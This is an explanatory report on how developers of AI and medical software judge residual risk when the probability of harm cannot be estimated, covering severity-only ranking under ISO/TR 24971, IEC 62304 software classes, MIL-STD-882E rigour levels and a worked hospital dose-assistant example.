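# Accepting residual risk in early AI development when the probability of harm is unknown

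## What is residual risk, and why can its probability be unknown early on?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has put safeguards in place. The idea comes from product safety, where engineers apply it to machinery, medical devices and other goods that nobody can make entirely harmless. Lawmakers have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep residual risk at an acceptable level, and it defines risk as safety engineers do, as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the European Commission has not yet presented a method for calculating risk.

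Early in a project, the probability of harm is usually harder to estimate than its severity. A developer can often describe how bad an outcome would be long before anyone can estimate how often it will happen.

### The terms

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A safeguard (ISO/IEC's term is "risk reduction measure") is anything that removes a hazard or reduces a risk.

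Suppose a company is building an assistant that drafts drug doses for hospital nurses. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to produce text. A wrong dose in a draft is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when a nurse is about to give that dose to a patient, and the harm occurs if the patient is poisoned. As a safeguard, the company might require a pharmacist to approve every draft. The residual risk then comes from the wrong doses that the pharmacist misses.

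"Risk" has a second technical meaning, which often causes confusion. General management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad, and several AI standards have adopted that wording. The final draft of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a guide to machine learning in medical devices, treats that meaning as one for organisations and businesses, and uses "risk" only in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The rest of this report uses the word in the same way.

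Under these definitions, safety means freedom from intolerable risk, not from all risk. Developers therefore have to decide how much risk is tolerable. The rules they use are called risk acceptability criteria, and they should set them before assessing any risks, because otherwise the results could influence the criteria.

### The cycle

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, arranges the work as a cycle. The official guidance on applying it is ISO/TR 24971:2020, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023) reprints unchanged. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) borrows from this cycle for AI in workplace safety because the human body, in which medical devices have to work, is also too complex to test completely.

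The cycle starts with analysis, in which the developer writes down the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards and hazardous situations, and estimates the risk of each. In evaluation, the developer compares those estimates with the criteria. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, the developer moves to control, in a fixed order of preference: design the hazard out, then add protective devices, then warn and instruct the user. ISO/IEC base this order on experience. Features built into a design tend to keep working, whereas guards break or people bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

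The developer then re-evaluates the risk. It verifies that the safeguard is in the product and, separately, that it works. It also looks for new risks that the safeguard has introduced (nurses might stop checking doses because they know a pharmacist will). It judges the remaining risk by the same method and criteria as before. If the residual risk fails those criteria, the developer repeats the process to reduce it further or, if that is impracticable, may weigh it against the medical benefit. The cycle continues after release, as reports come in from real use.

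An unknown probability causes the most trouble when the risk is re-evaluated after a control is added. The pharmacist's check is meant only to make poisonings rarer; it does not make them less severe. A developer who cannot estimate how often poisonings happened before the check, or how often they happen now, cannot tell how much it reduced the risk. The guidance for such cases is to judge the risk by severity alone, but this rule has its own difficulties.

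### Splitting the probability in two

Analysts often break the probability of harm, P, into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

The Bureau of Indian Standards text works this through for an insulated wire at 220 volts beneath the cover of a medical device. Four events have to coincide before the wire endangers anyone. Cracks damage the insulation (probability 0.01), the insulation falls off the wire (0.1), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), and the user removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying them gives

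P1 = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

The user is now exposed to a live wire but may never touch it. The probability of touching it and dying, P2, is 0.001, so

P = 0.00001 × 0.001 = 0.00000001

or one in a hundred million. A single hazardous situation can lead to several harms, each with its own P2. For a burn P2 is 0.01 and for mere discomfort 0.1, which puts P at one in ten million and one in a million.

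Safeguards act on different parts of this calculation. A switch that cuts the power when the cover comes off would lower P1. An alarm that warns the user away from the exposed wire would lower P2. Running the device at a low voltage would lower the severity.

Multiplying the four figures is valid only if the events are independent. If cracked insulation makes the device misbehave, and misbehaving devices are the ones that people open, then the chance of a removed cover might be close to 1 when the insulation is cracked, and the true P would be nearly ten times the calculated one. The example also doesn't say whether one in a hundred million is the probability per use, per device, per hour or per population. All are legitimate choices, but they can make the same risk look negligible or serious. Gasiola and colleagues note that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system may be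 tiny while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is high. For a service that answers a billion requests a day, one death per hundred million requests would mean about ten deaths a day.

If a developer can estimate only one of the two parts, the cautious course is to set the other to 1. In the electric-shock example, if P2 is unknown, the probability of harm still has an upper limit of 0.00001, which may be low enough for the developer to accept the risk. If both parts are unknown, the upper limit is 1, which doesn't help the developer decide whether the risk is acceptable.

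### What counts as early

"Early" covers the concept, the prototype and the first trained model, up to wide release. Developers can learn different things at each stage. At the concept stage, there is nothing to test. A prototype shows how the system behaves, but only on inputs its builders thought of. The first trained model produces test results, but not yet from a population of real users.

Safety engineers have a technique for this period called preliminary hazard analysis, which suits projects with few settled design details. The analyst still has to identify both P1 and P2 by the end. That may be reasonable for a new kind of infusion pump, because older pumps exist and their parts have known failure rates. For the dose assistant, the analyst would have to leave most of the entries blank.

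### Why an AI developer may lack the numbers

The simplest reason is that nobody has used the system yet. Probability estimates normally come from past designs, experiments, simulations and field reports, or from expert judgement when those are lacking. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, class many AI systems as "experimental technologies", the philosopher van de Poel's term for technologies with too little operational experience for anyone to readily assess their benefits and risks. Substitutes for that experience are also hard to find. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes test environments close to real-world conditions as intractable. Before its first ward trial, the dose assistant has handled no prescriptions, so neither it nor its safeguards has a track record. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems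 in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that many controls on the most advanced general-purpose models lack sustained evidence from deployment, so the risk that remains after safeguards is as uncertain as the risk before them.

Whether the probability can be estimated also depends on the kind of fault. Cracked insulation is a random fault, caused by wear, heat or corrosion, and engineers can often estimate how often such faults occur by watching enough parts age. A systematic fault is an error in design, data or specification. It causes failure whenever certain conditions arise, and only then. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, measuring the frequency of systematic faults is laborious and there is no agreed method for estimating it. In machine learning, gaps in the training data are a typical cause, since, as Steimers and Schneider explain, a model trained on incomplete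 or faulty data will reproduce the defect. If the dose assistant learned only from adult records, it may repeatedly go wrong on children, and no ageing test will reveal that fault.

Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. A developer can measure this variation by asking the question a thousand times, but the test doesn't measure how often real users will ask it.

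That depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. Say the dose assistant errs in 20% of drafts for children and 0.1% of drafts for adults. In a hospital where 1% of patients are children, its overall error rate is about 0.3%. Where 95% are children, it is about 19%, even though the model and its fault are the same. A company that doesn't know which hospitals will buy the product cannot tell which error rate to expect. General-purpose models make this harder, because their makers may not anticipate what other people will build on them. Zanotti and colleagues mention uses in medicine, finance, programming and education for the same kind of model.

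People may also misuse a system on purpose. Someone who wants the dose assistant to reveal a lethal quantity of a drug will rephrase the request until a version gets through, so a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary requests may be nearly certain for that person. The probability of harm depends on how many such people there are, how persistent they are, and whether the system gives them anything they could not get elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues consider existing frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and they caution that tests of a model's capabilities measure only one component of risk.

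The probability of harm is also hard to estimate because the system keeps changing. Retraining the dose assistant with children's records might reduce its errors for children but make its drafts for adults with kidney disease slightly worse. A year of good results from the old version would then be evidence about a somewhat different product. Some systems learn continuously from new patient data, as ISO notes in its draft, so there may be no fixed version to gather evidence about. Even without retraining, a model can become more capable when given better tools or more computing time than it had during testing.

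Finally, some harms have never happened. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon, and Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about loss of control, for which there are no relevant historical data. Statisticians disagree about how to estimate probability in such cases. A frequentist, who reads probability as observed frequency, may report zero. A Bayesian, who starts from a prior degree of belief and updates it on evidence, will report something above zero, but without observations that estimate mostly reflects the prior. The frequentist reading is more dangerous in practice because it gives a company a reason to collect less data, since with no observations the company can report zero risk.

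Some of these reasons last longer than others. Use builds up a record and reveals the operational profile, so a developer releasing the tenth version of a popular chatbot knows a good deal about what people will ask of it. Deliberate misuse and changing versions remain a problem for as long as the product exists. Data on an unprecedented catastrophe would become available only after it had happened.

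### Three states of knowledge

All this leaves a developer in one of three positions with respect to any given probability, and they call for different treatment.

Sometimes the probability of harm is a known frequency, because there are enough comparable cases, from past use or realistic testing, to count the failures and divide by the total. The dose assistant's error rate would be known in this way if the system had run unchanged for two years in similar hospitals, with someone checking every draft.

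Another is a probability held with wide uncertainty. Evidence, or at least informed judgement, supports a broad range or a ceiling ("no worse than one in a thousand") but no single value. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are at best of this kind, even when they are given to a decimal place. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave their judgements over repeated rounds. Their mean probability that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, under business as usual, was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval appears to describe the precision of the experts' average. If so, polling more experts would narrow it even if none of them knew more about AI.

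In the last case, the developer has no defensible number at all. Anyone can be pressed into naming odds, so a Bayesian may object that this case does not exist, but accepting a risk requires a number that can survive a challenge. If a critic could multiply the figure by a thousand without contradicting any evidence, a developer cannot use it to judge which side of the limit the risk falls on. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance divides probabilities in much the same way, into those known precisely, those known imprecisely, as with expert estimates, and those that nobody can estimate, with software failure as its example of the last.

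One hazard can involve more than one of these states. Doctors may know what a tenfold overdose of a particular drug does to a patient, so P2 is close to a known frequency, while nobody can yet estimate how often the assistant will lead a nurse to give one. Deciding whether a probability is highly uncertain or has no defensible estimate at all takes judgement, and a developer may be tempted to choose whichever answer has more convenient consequences.

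## How does ranking by severity alone work, and what can it not show?

When nobody can estimate how likely a harm is, medical device makers can judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. This fallback is set out in clause 5.5.3 of ISO/TR 24971:2020, guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints. It works well for deciding which hazards to tackle first, but much less well for judging what a safeguard has achieved.

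### The rule

The clause gives four examples of probabilities that are hard to estimate: software failure, sabotage or tampering, new hazards that scientists understand poorly, and some toxic substances that may have no safe dose. Its example of a new hazard is mad cow disease. Nobody could quantify the risk of transmission while researchers knew only roughly how infectious the agent was. An AI system can fit the first three examples at once, since it is software, people attack it, and some of its failures are new.

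Manufacturers should rank risks by severity alone only as a last resort. If a probability estimate is merely doubtful, the manufacturer should first try a broad range or an upper limit. A qualitative judgement from experts is also better than a highly uncertain figure. If these options fail, the manufacturer should judge the risk by severity alone, using rules it should already have included in its risk acceptability criteria.

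The guidance gives an example scale with five levels of severity: negligible (inconvenience or passing discomfort), minor, serious, critical and catastrophic (death). The definitions should not include probability. The company building the hospital dose assistant would rank a lethal overdose highest, then one that permanently damages the kidneys, then one that causes a day of nausea, without needing to know which is most common.

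The clause also sets an order for safeguards. The manufacturer should first try to prevent the hazardous situation entirely, or to prevent it from leading to harm. If neither is possible, it should make the harm less severe. This order is slightly odd, because the preferred measures lower P1 and P2, and the manufacturer is using this clause because it could not estimate the probability of harm. A severity ranking can show complete prevention, because a hazard that cannot arise is removed from the list. For example, an assistant that refuses to handle a drug at all cannot draft a wrong dose of it. But most prevention is partial, and a severity ranking cannot show partial prevention.

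### Software failure treated as certain

The first edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, set a stricter version of this rule in 2006. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the standard's drafters saw no agreed way to estimate software failure with traditional statistics. Manufacturers therefore had to assume a 100% probability of failure wherever software could cause a hazard by departing from its specification.

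Three years later, IEC's *Medical device software* (2009), a guide to applying ISO 14971 to software, explained the reasoning. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they occur because someone specified the wrong response to an input or made a mistake in the code. IEC advised analysts to look for such faults instead of estimating their probability, and expected them to judge most software risks on severity alone.

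Practitioners then had to fit this advice into their existing forms. Many companies score severity and probability from 1 to 5 and use a chart to look up whether the risk is acceptable. On Elsmar, a forum for quality managers, a user called Agent J asked whether "severity alone" meant reading the chart at the highest probability, the lowest, or somewhere in between. In another thread there, *Software Risk Management & probability of occurrence as per IEC 62304*, a contributor initially assigned every software hazard the highest probability, then relied on effective controls to bring the risk down. These two posts show where the rule is hard to apply, though they don't establish what the industry does. The contributor's approach still requires someone to judge the likelihood of harm after the controls are in place, and the rule was introduced because nobody could make that judgement.

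The assumption of certain failure also gave absurd results when manufacturers used it to accept or reject risks. The Johner Institute gives the example of a standalone program that displays the wrong medication. If the program is assumed to always fail, the patient avoids harm only if someone notices the error or the patient tolerates the wrong drug. The probability of harm is then between 1% and just under 100%, which hardly any manufacturer's criteria would allow. Applied literally, the rule would keep most standalone medical software off the market.

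The institute also suggests telling auditors that a single passed test refutes the 100% figure. That argument is weaker, because the figure is a cautious upper limit, and a program that passes every test on adult doses may still fail for every child.

Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, told the institute that the assumption was meant only for sorting software into safety classes, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), rewrote the classification rules, and the standard now limits the assumption to classification. Software belongs in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable once the manufacturer has accounted for safeguards outside the software. If the risk is still unacceptable, the software belongs in class B if the worst result is a non-serious injury, and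 in class C if it is serious injury or death. The class determines which development tasks the manufacturer must carry out.

External safeguards can therefore change the class, which they could not do under a pure severity ranking. IEC's examples are hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures. A pharmacist's approval is a health care procedure, so it could in principle move the dose assistant from class C to class A. According to the Johner Institute's guide to the classes, a component that monitors another within the same software system may reduce risk but does not lower the class, so a filter inside the assistant could not lower it.

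The company would still have to show that the pharmacist makes the risk acceptable. With the probability of software failure set at 1, it would have to estimate how often a pharmacist would miss an error if every draft contained one. That is also hard, but the company can at least test pharmacists.

### New guidance for machine learning

In June 2026, ISO published a companion to this guidance for medical devices that use machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2. The final draft adds no new process or requirements. It also separates the criteria for accepting a model from those for accepting risk. A team might require its model to find 95% of tumours, but meeting that target would not show that the harm from the missed 5% is acceptable.

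Most of the new material helps manufacturers find hazards. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, singles out a 15-row table as the most useful part. The table traces problems such as poor data, biased data and users' excessive trust to the harm they could cause, and lists possible safeguards for each. ISO also added a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning.

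The specification gives much less help with quantities. According to NSF, it mentions topics such as sample size and the thresholds for detecting drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) but does not develop them. Manufacturers can learn from it which issues to consider, but rarely how much they matter or how to measure them. A company that could not estimate its probability of harm before June 2026 is therefore little better able to do so now.

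ISO also excluded devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF calls this self-contradictory, because such models fit the specification's own definition of machine learning. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers hybrid products, such as a language model that may only choose from a fixed set of answers, so their makers will have to decide for themselves and justify the decision. The exclusion still makes some engineering sense. NSF observes that the specification assumes a limited range of outputs and a right answer to compare them with, and free text often has neither. The dose assistant falls outside the new document, so its developer has only ISO 14971 and the general guidance, including clause 5.5.3.

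### Setting the unknown probability to 1

The electric-shock example shows how much the result can change when a developer sets an unknown part of the probability to 1. With every figure known, the probability of death was one in a hundred million. Suppose instead that the device is new and nobody can estimate P1. Then

P = 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

which is a hundred thousand times higher, although nothing about the device has changed.

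The guidance includes an example of five probability bands. "Frequent" means 0.001 or more, and each of the next three bands, "probable", "occasional" and "remote", covers a range ten times lower than the one before. "Improbable" means anything below one in a million. The three harms in the example fall into these bands as follows:

| Harm | P2 | P when P1 is 0.00001 | P when P1 is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
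| Discomfort | 0.1 | 0.000001 (remote) | 0.1 (frequent) |
| Burn | 0.01 | 0.0000001 (improbable) | 0.01 (frequent) |
| Death | 0.001 | 0.00000001 (improbable) | 0.001 (frequent) |

Death moves from the lowest band to the highest, but only barely, because "frequent" begins at exactly 0.001. The other two harms also end up in the highest band, so a manufacturer who uses these bands can rank the three only by severity.

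The guidance recommends this substitution only for extreme cases because it gives only an upper bound. The true probability lies between zero and the part that the developer knows. Say a company accepts a probability of death of up to one in a million. If the known part is below that, the company can accept the risk whatever the other part is. If the known part is 0.001, the true probability could be above or below the limit. The guidance also allows the substitution when the result is so high that the risk clearly needs reducing. Reducing it is prudent, but the high result doesn't prove that the risk is high, since the unknown part might be tiny.

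The substitution also hides the effect of some safeguards. With P1 held at 1, the calculated probability of death stays at 0.001 whether the switch that cuts the power when the cover comes off always works or never does. An alarm that made P2 ten times smaller would lower that figure, because P2 is still estimated.

Developers can lose less information by assigning a probability of 1 only to the event they know nothing about. If the chance of cracked insulation is the only unknown in the example, then P1 is 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, and the probability of death is one in a million, which is "remote" instead of "frequent". This result still depends on the other events being independent of the cracks.

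Medical Device HQ, a training company, similarly notes that even if software is certain to fail, the probability of harm depends on how it fails. In its example, a program recommends one of five drugs, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If the program always recommended drug A, it would expose 1% of patients to an allergic reaction, but if it picked among the five at random, it would expose 0.2%.

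### Why the rank does not move

The main problem with severity-only ranking follows from rules that each look reasonable:

1. A manufacturer must judge residual risk by the same method and criteria as the initial risk.
2. Where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the method is to judge by severity alone.
3. Most safeguards make harm rarer, but no milder when it happens.
4. So with most safeguards, a hazard has the same rank afterwards as it had before.

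If the company building the dose assistant ranks hazards by severity alone, the pharmacist's check cannot affect which hazards it accepts. Suppose the company decides that it cannot accept any hazard that might kill a patient. The assistant then fails with or without the check, whether pharmacists catch 10% of lethal drafts or 99.9%. If the company instead decides that it can accept such a hazard, it could have done so without the check.

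The third step is an empirical claim, and the guidance's examples support it. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists twelve kinds of safeguard. One removes the hazard, and two reduce severity, for instance by running a motor at low power or telling users to rinse off a spilled chemical at once. The other nine, which include guards, alarms, warnings and training, work mainly by making harm less likely. So do common safeguards for language models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output or having a person review it.

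Even safeguards meant to reduce severity may not change a hazard's rank. The company could cap the dose in every draft at twice the normal maximum, so that a wrong dose would do less damage. But a software cap can fail, and the patient could then still receive a lethal dose. If the company ranks hazards by their worst outcome, this one stays at "catastrophic". Running a device at a low voltage can lower the rank, because the device then has no lethal voltage to deliver.

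The company may well have evidence that its safeguard works. It could plant 1,000 wrong doses among the drafts and find that pharmacists caught 950. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the check cuts the number of wrong doses reaching patients by about 95%. The company still wouldn't know how many poisonings that prevents or how many remain, but it would have learned something important about its safeguard that a severity scale cannot reflect.

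There are several ways out, and each gives up or supplements one of the steps:

- The developer can look for safeguards that remove the hazard or put a physical limit on the harm. This is the best answer where it is available, but it often means removing the useful function as well.
- It can obtain some information about probability after all, by testing, by sorting hazards into rough likelihood levels, or by asking experts to make estimates or work through scenarios.
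- It can judge something else in place of probability, such as how strictly it developed the system or how strong the safeguards are.
- It can weigh the residual risk against the medical benefit, but that comparison is also hard to make without some idea of how large the risk is.
- It can hold the product back, or release it to so few people that even a bad result would do limited damage.

A developer could also drop the first step and use a different method after adding the safeguard. But without the requirement to keep the same method, a company whose product had failed one test could look for an easier one.

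### A mammography robot

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks hazards this way for MammoBot, a real system at an early stage of development. The two-armed robot holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. The team designed it for women with little upper-body strength, including many wheelchair users, because staff cannot hold a patient during the exposure without receiving radiation themselves. The team has tried the research prototype on a weighted mannequin and on one of its own members.

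The team first mapped a screening session step by step with radiographers, roboticists and people with experience of restricted mobility, then analysed the map with two techniques. In Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), analysts ask what would happen if each step were omitted, done when it should not be, done too early or too late, or done with a wrong value. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find unsafe actions that can occur even when every component works. The team used it to examine human mistakes, such as a radiographer approving a movement without checking the safety margins, or a patient moving before the robot has let go. Many of the hazards came from bad timing and from people misreading what the robot was doing, with no broken part involved.

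Each hazard received one of four severity levels. "High" hazards have a direct or credible path to patient harm, unsafe motion, unintended X-ray exposure, or operation outside safety limits. "Medium" hazards could become unsafe if nobody deals with them. "Low" hazards mainly interrupt the work, and "annoyance" hazards cause delay, frustration, or mild anxiety.

One of the "high" hazards is an X-ray that fires before the patient and the robot's arms are still. The image may be useless, and the patient would then need a second dose of radiation. The SHARD analysis traced this hazard to a failed interlock, a wrong readiness signal or a bypassed check, while the STPA analysis found that a radiographer in a hurry could also cause it. The original design required the robot only to hold the patient's posture and report any deviation. The team changed this requirement so that the system permits an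 exposure only when the posture is stable, the arms are still and the patient is ready. It also added requirement R24, which keeps the X-ray locked until the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. In all, the team tightened all 19 original requirements and added eight.

The paper gives no probability estimates and accounts for likelihood only through its wording. SHARD analysts propose changes for deviations that are "plausible", a "high" hazard needs a "credible" path to harm, and the levels reflect the "immediacy" of the consequences as well as their severity. The scale is therefore not based purely on severity, but it cannot be used to work out how often an early X-ray would happen.

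The team also did not rank the hazards again after changing the design. If it had, the early X-ray would presumably still be "high", because the new lock would not make an unwanted dose of radiation less severe. The lock's value depends on how often it fails, and a failed interlock was already among the causes of the hazard. Stefanakos and colleagues present their results as material for later design and testing rather than as "evidence of assured safety", and they plan usability studies, simulation and eventually clinical trials.

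### The case for ranking by severity

MammoBot also shows why engineers keep using severity rankings. The team had no patients and no failure records, yet it found weaknesses and turned them into specific requirements while the design was still easy to change. To get a probability, the team would have had to wait for the trials, when changes cost more and a patient might already have been hurt. IEC gave much the same reason for telling software analysts to concentrate on finding faults.

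A severity ranking also protects against invented probabilities, which is valuable when a company has a strong interest in a low estimate. If the dose assistant's developer had to enter a probability for a lethal overdose, someone under pressure to release the product could write "improbable", and the hazard might then be overlooked because the entry would be hard to disprove. Arguing that a lethal overdose is not serious would be much more difficult.

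Ranking by severity alone ignores how often things happen. A lethal error that would occur once in a century of use ranks above a slight underdose that affects thousands of patients a week, even if the underdoses do more harm in total. The ranking also produces many ties. Of the 77 deviations in MammoBot's SHARD analysis, 33 are "high". A team with time to fix only ten of these before the first trial could not choose them by level alone. It would need at least a rough idea of which were most likely to happen.

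## Can strict development or strong safeguards stand in for a probability?

A developer who cannot estimate the probability of harm usually knows other things about the system, such as how carefully its engineers built it and what would have to go wrong before anyone got hurt. Safety engineers have tried to use this knowledge in place of a probability. Many industries already require stricter development for software that could do more damage. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has promoted a newer idea, which is to score the strength of safeguards.

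### Setting the work by severity and control

A level of rigour is a required amount of analysis and testing, which rises with how much depends on the component. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets such levels for software in military systems. Like the drafters of the medical software standard, the department saw no reliable way to estimate how often software fails, so it uses the degree of control that the software has over hardware instead. There are five categories:

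1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous: an operator or an independent mechanism has time to step in, but an accident can follow if neither does.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or it supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
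4. Influential: the software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact.

The category and the severity of the worst outcome together give a criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
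| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 leaves out the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

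Suppose a military hospital wants to buy the dose assistant. An overdose can kill, so the severity is catastrophic. If the assistant programmed an infusion pump directly and nobody could stop a bad dose in time, it would be in control category 1. If an alarm gave a nurse time to stop the pump, it would be in category 2. The index is 1 in both cases. An assistant that only drafts doses could be in category 3, with an index of 2, but only if several independent safeguards cover a wrong dose. A pharmacist's review is one safeguard, so the company might have to add a separate check on dose ranges that doesn't rely on the language model.

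The matrix is better than ranking by severity alone, because adding safeguards can change the result. But the result only determines how much work the developer has to do, and the Department of Defense states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk". The matrix also takes little account of how well the safeguards work. Once the company has enough independent safeguards, the assistant is in category 3 no matter how many lethal drafts the company's pharmacists miss.

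The standard also requires that, if the tasks for a software component are missing or incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as "high" for index 1, "serious" for index 2, "medium" for index 3 or "low" for index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the work or seeks formal acceptance of the risk, and a representative of the users must agree to accept a serious or high risk. This gives a developer with no probability estimate a cautious default. Once the tasks are finished, however, someone has to work out the remaining risk from the results, and the standard offers only an example of how to do this.

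The tasks are also poorly suited to language models. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. An analyst could read every line of the code and learn very little about which doses the model will get wrong.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation ties the level of rigour more directly to severity. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure to E for software with no effect on safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, but assigning software to level A does not imply any particular failure rate for it.

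ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, combines severity with two other ratings. Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Severity and controllability are rated up to 3 and exposure up to 4, and a controllability rating of 3 means the harm is hardest to avoid. When none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A sum of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

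For example, a team might find that its driver-assistance system can brake hard for no reason. If the team rates severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 2, the sum is 9 and the level is C. If the fault could cause harm only on icy roads, exposure might fall to 2, which would lower the level to A. The standard uses some information about likelihood, since exposure affects P1 and controllability affects P2. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but none for how often the software fails.

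*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how military projects could also use the car standard, because the military standard gives little guidance on which measures suit which level of risk.

### What the standards ask of AI

Standards bodies have started to adapt these schemes to AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its data, and argue from evidence that the component meets those requirements. The specification doesn't provide a way to convert that work into a failure rate.

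ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI in safety functions more generally. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. It places AI technologies in three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods. A large language model that made safety decisions by itself would be hard to place in any other class. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

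The US military has moved more slowly. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists a September 2023 amendment as the current version of the military standard. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defence procurement staff, programmes must assess AI hazards through the same process as other hazards. But in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from an Army safety office, Mutuel (2024) thought current safety requirements were probably unsuited to AI. The office had begun revising its software regulation, including the criteria for severity, control and rigour. AI was also on the list of topics for the next edition of the military standard.

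Mutuel also identifies the points in an AI project that raise safety concerns, such as whether the training covers the hazards, whether the training and testing models are independent, and whether validation is comprehensive. For the dose assistant, one such check might be whether the training records include enough children. This check would probably find more faults than reading the code.

### Does rigour make failure rare?

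The medical device guidance that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints presumes that the stricter the development process, the less likely systematic faults are to get into the product or stay there unnoticed. This is plausible, since reviews and tests find faults. The Department of Defense claims, more cautiously, that completing the required tasks increases confidence that the software will perform as specified.

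A team can implement software requirements perfectly and still produce a dangerous system if the requirements omit a dangerous situation. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Nancy Leveson argues that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, often incomplete ones. She concludes that there is no scientific basis for using levels of rigour to handle software risk.

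Leveson gives no accident figures for this claim in the article, and her conclusion is probably too strong for the military standard, because its three strictest levels require developers to analyse the requirements. But the analysts can easily miss the same thing as the people who wrote the requirements. In machine learning, the training data also partly serve as a specification. If the dose assistant's training records leave out children, rigorous testing on more adult records won't reveal the gap.

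There is also a dispute about whether a systematic fault can have a probability at all, given that it causes failure every time its conditions arise. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, show how it can. Take a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Let f(d) be 1 if the program gets input d wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let w(d) be the share of uses in which d comes up. The probability that a randomly chosen use fails is then

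P(failure) = Σ w(d) × f(d)

added up over all possible inputs. The program contains no randomness, so the probability comes entirely from the inputs. For a language model that varies its answers, f(d) could instead be the chance of a wrong answer to d.

The formula also shows why rigour is a poor measure of how often software fails. Strict development can change f by removing faults, but it doesn't affect w. Suppose a program has ten faults. One causes a failure once in every hundred uses, and each of the other nine causes one once in a million. If reviewers fix the nine rare faults, they remove 90% of the faults but less than 0.1% of the failures. If they fix only the common one, they remove almost all the failures. A record of the development work doesn't show which of these happened.

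Ladkin and Littlewood point to a related gap in IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. The standard gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, and each level carries a numerical reliability requirement. For a function that runs continuously, level 4 means a dangerous failure rate below one in 100 million hours. Software that performs part of a function takes on that function's level, and Ladkin argues that it necessarily takes on a reliability requirement too. Yet the standard recommends development methods instead of requiring the developer to demonstrate that the software is that reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to an assessor, though they think this should be routine.

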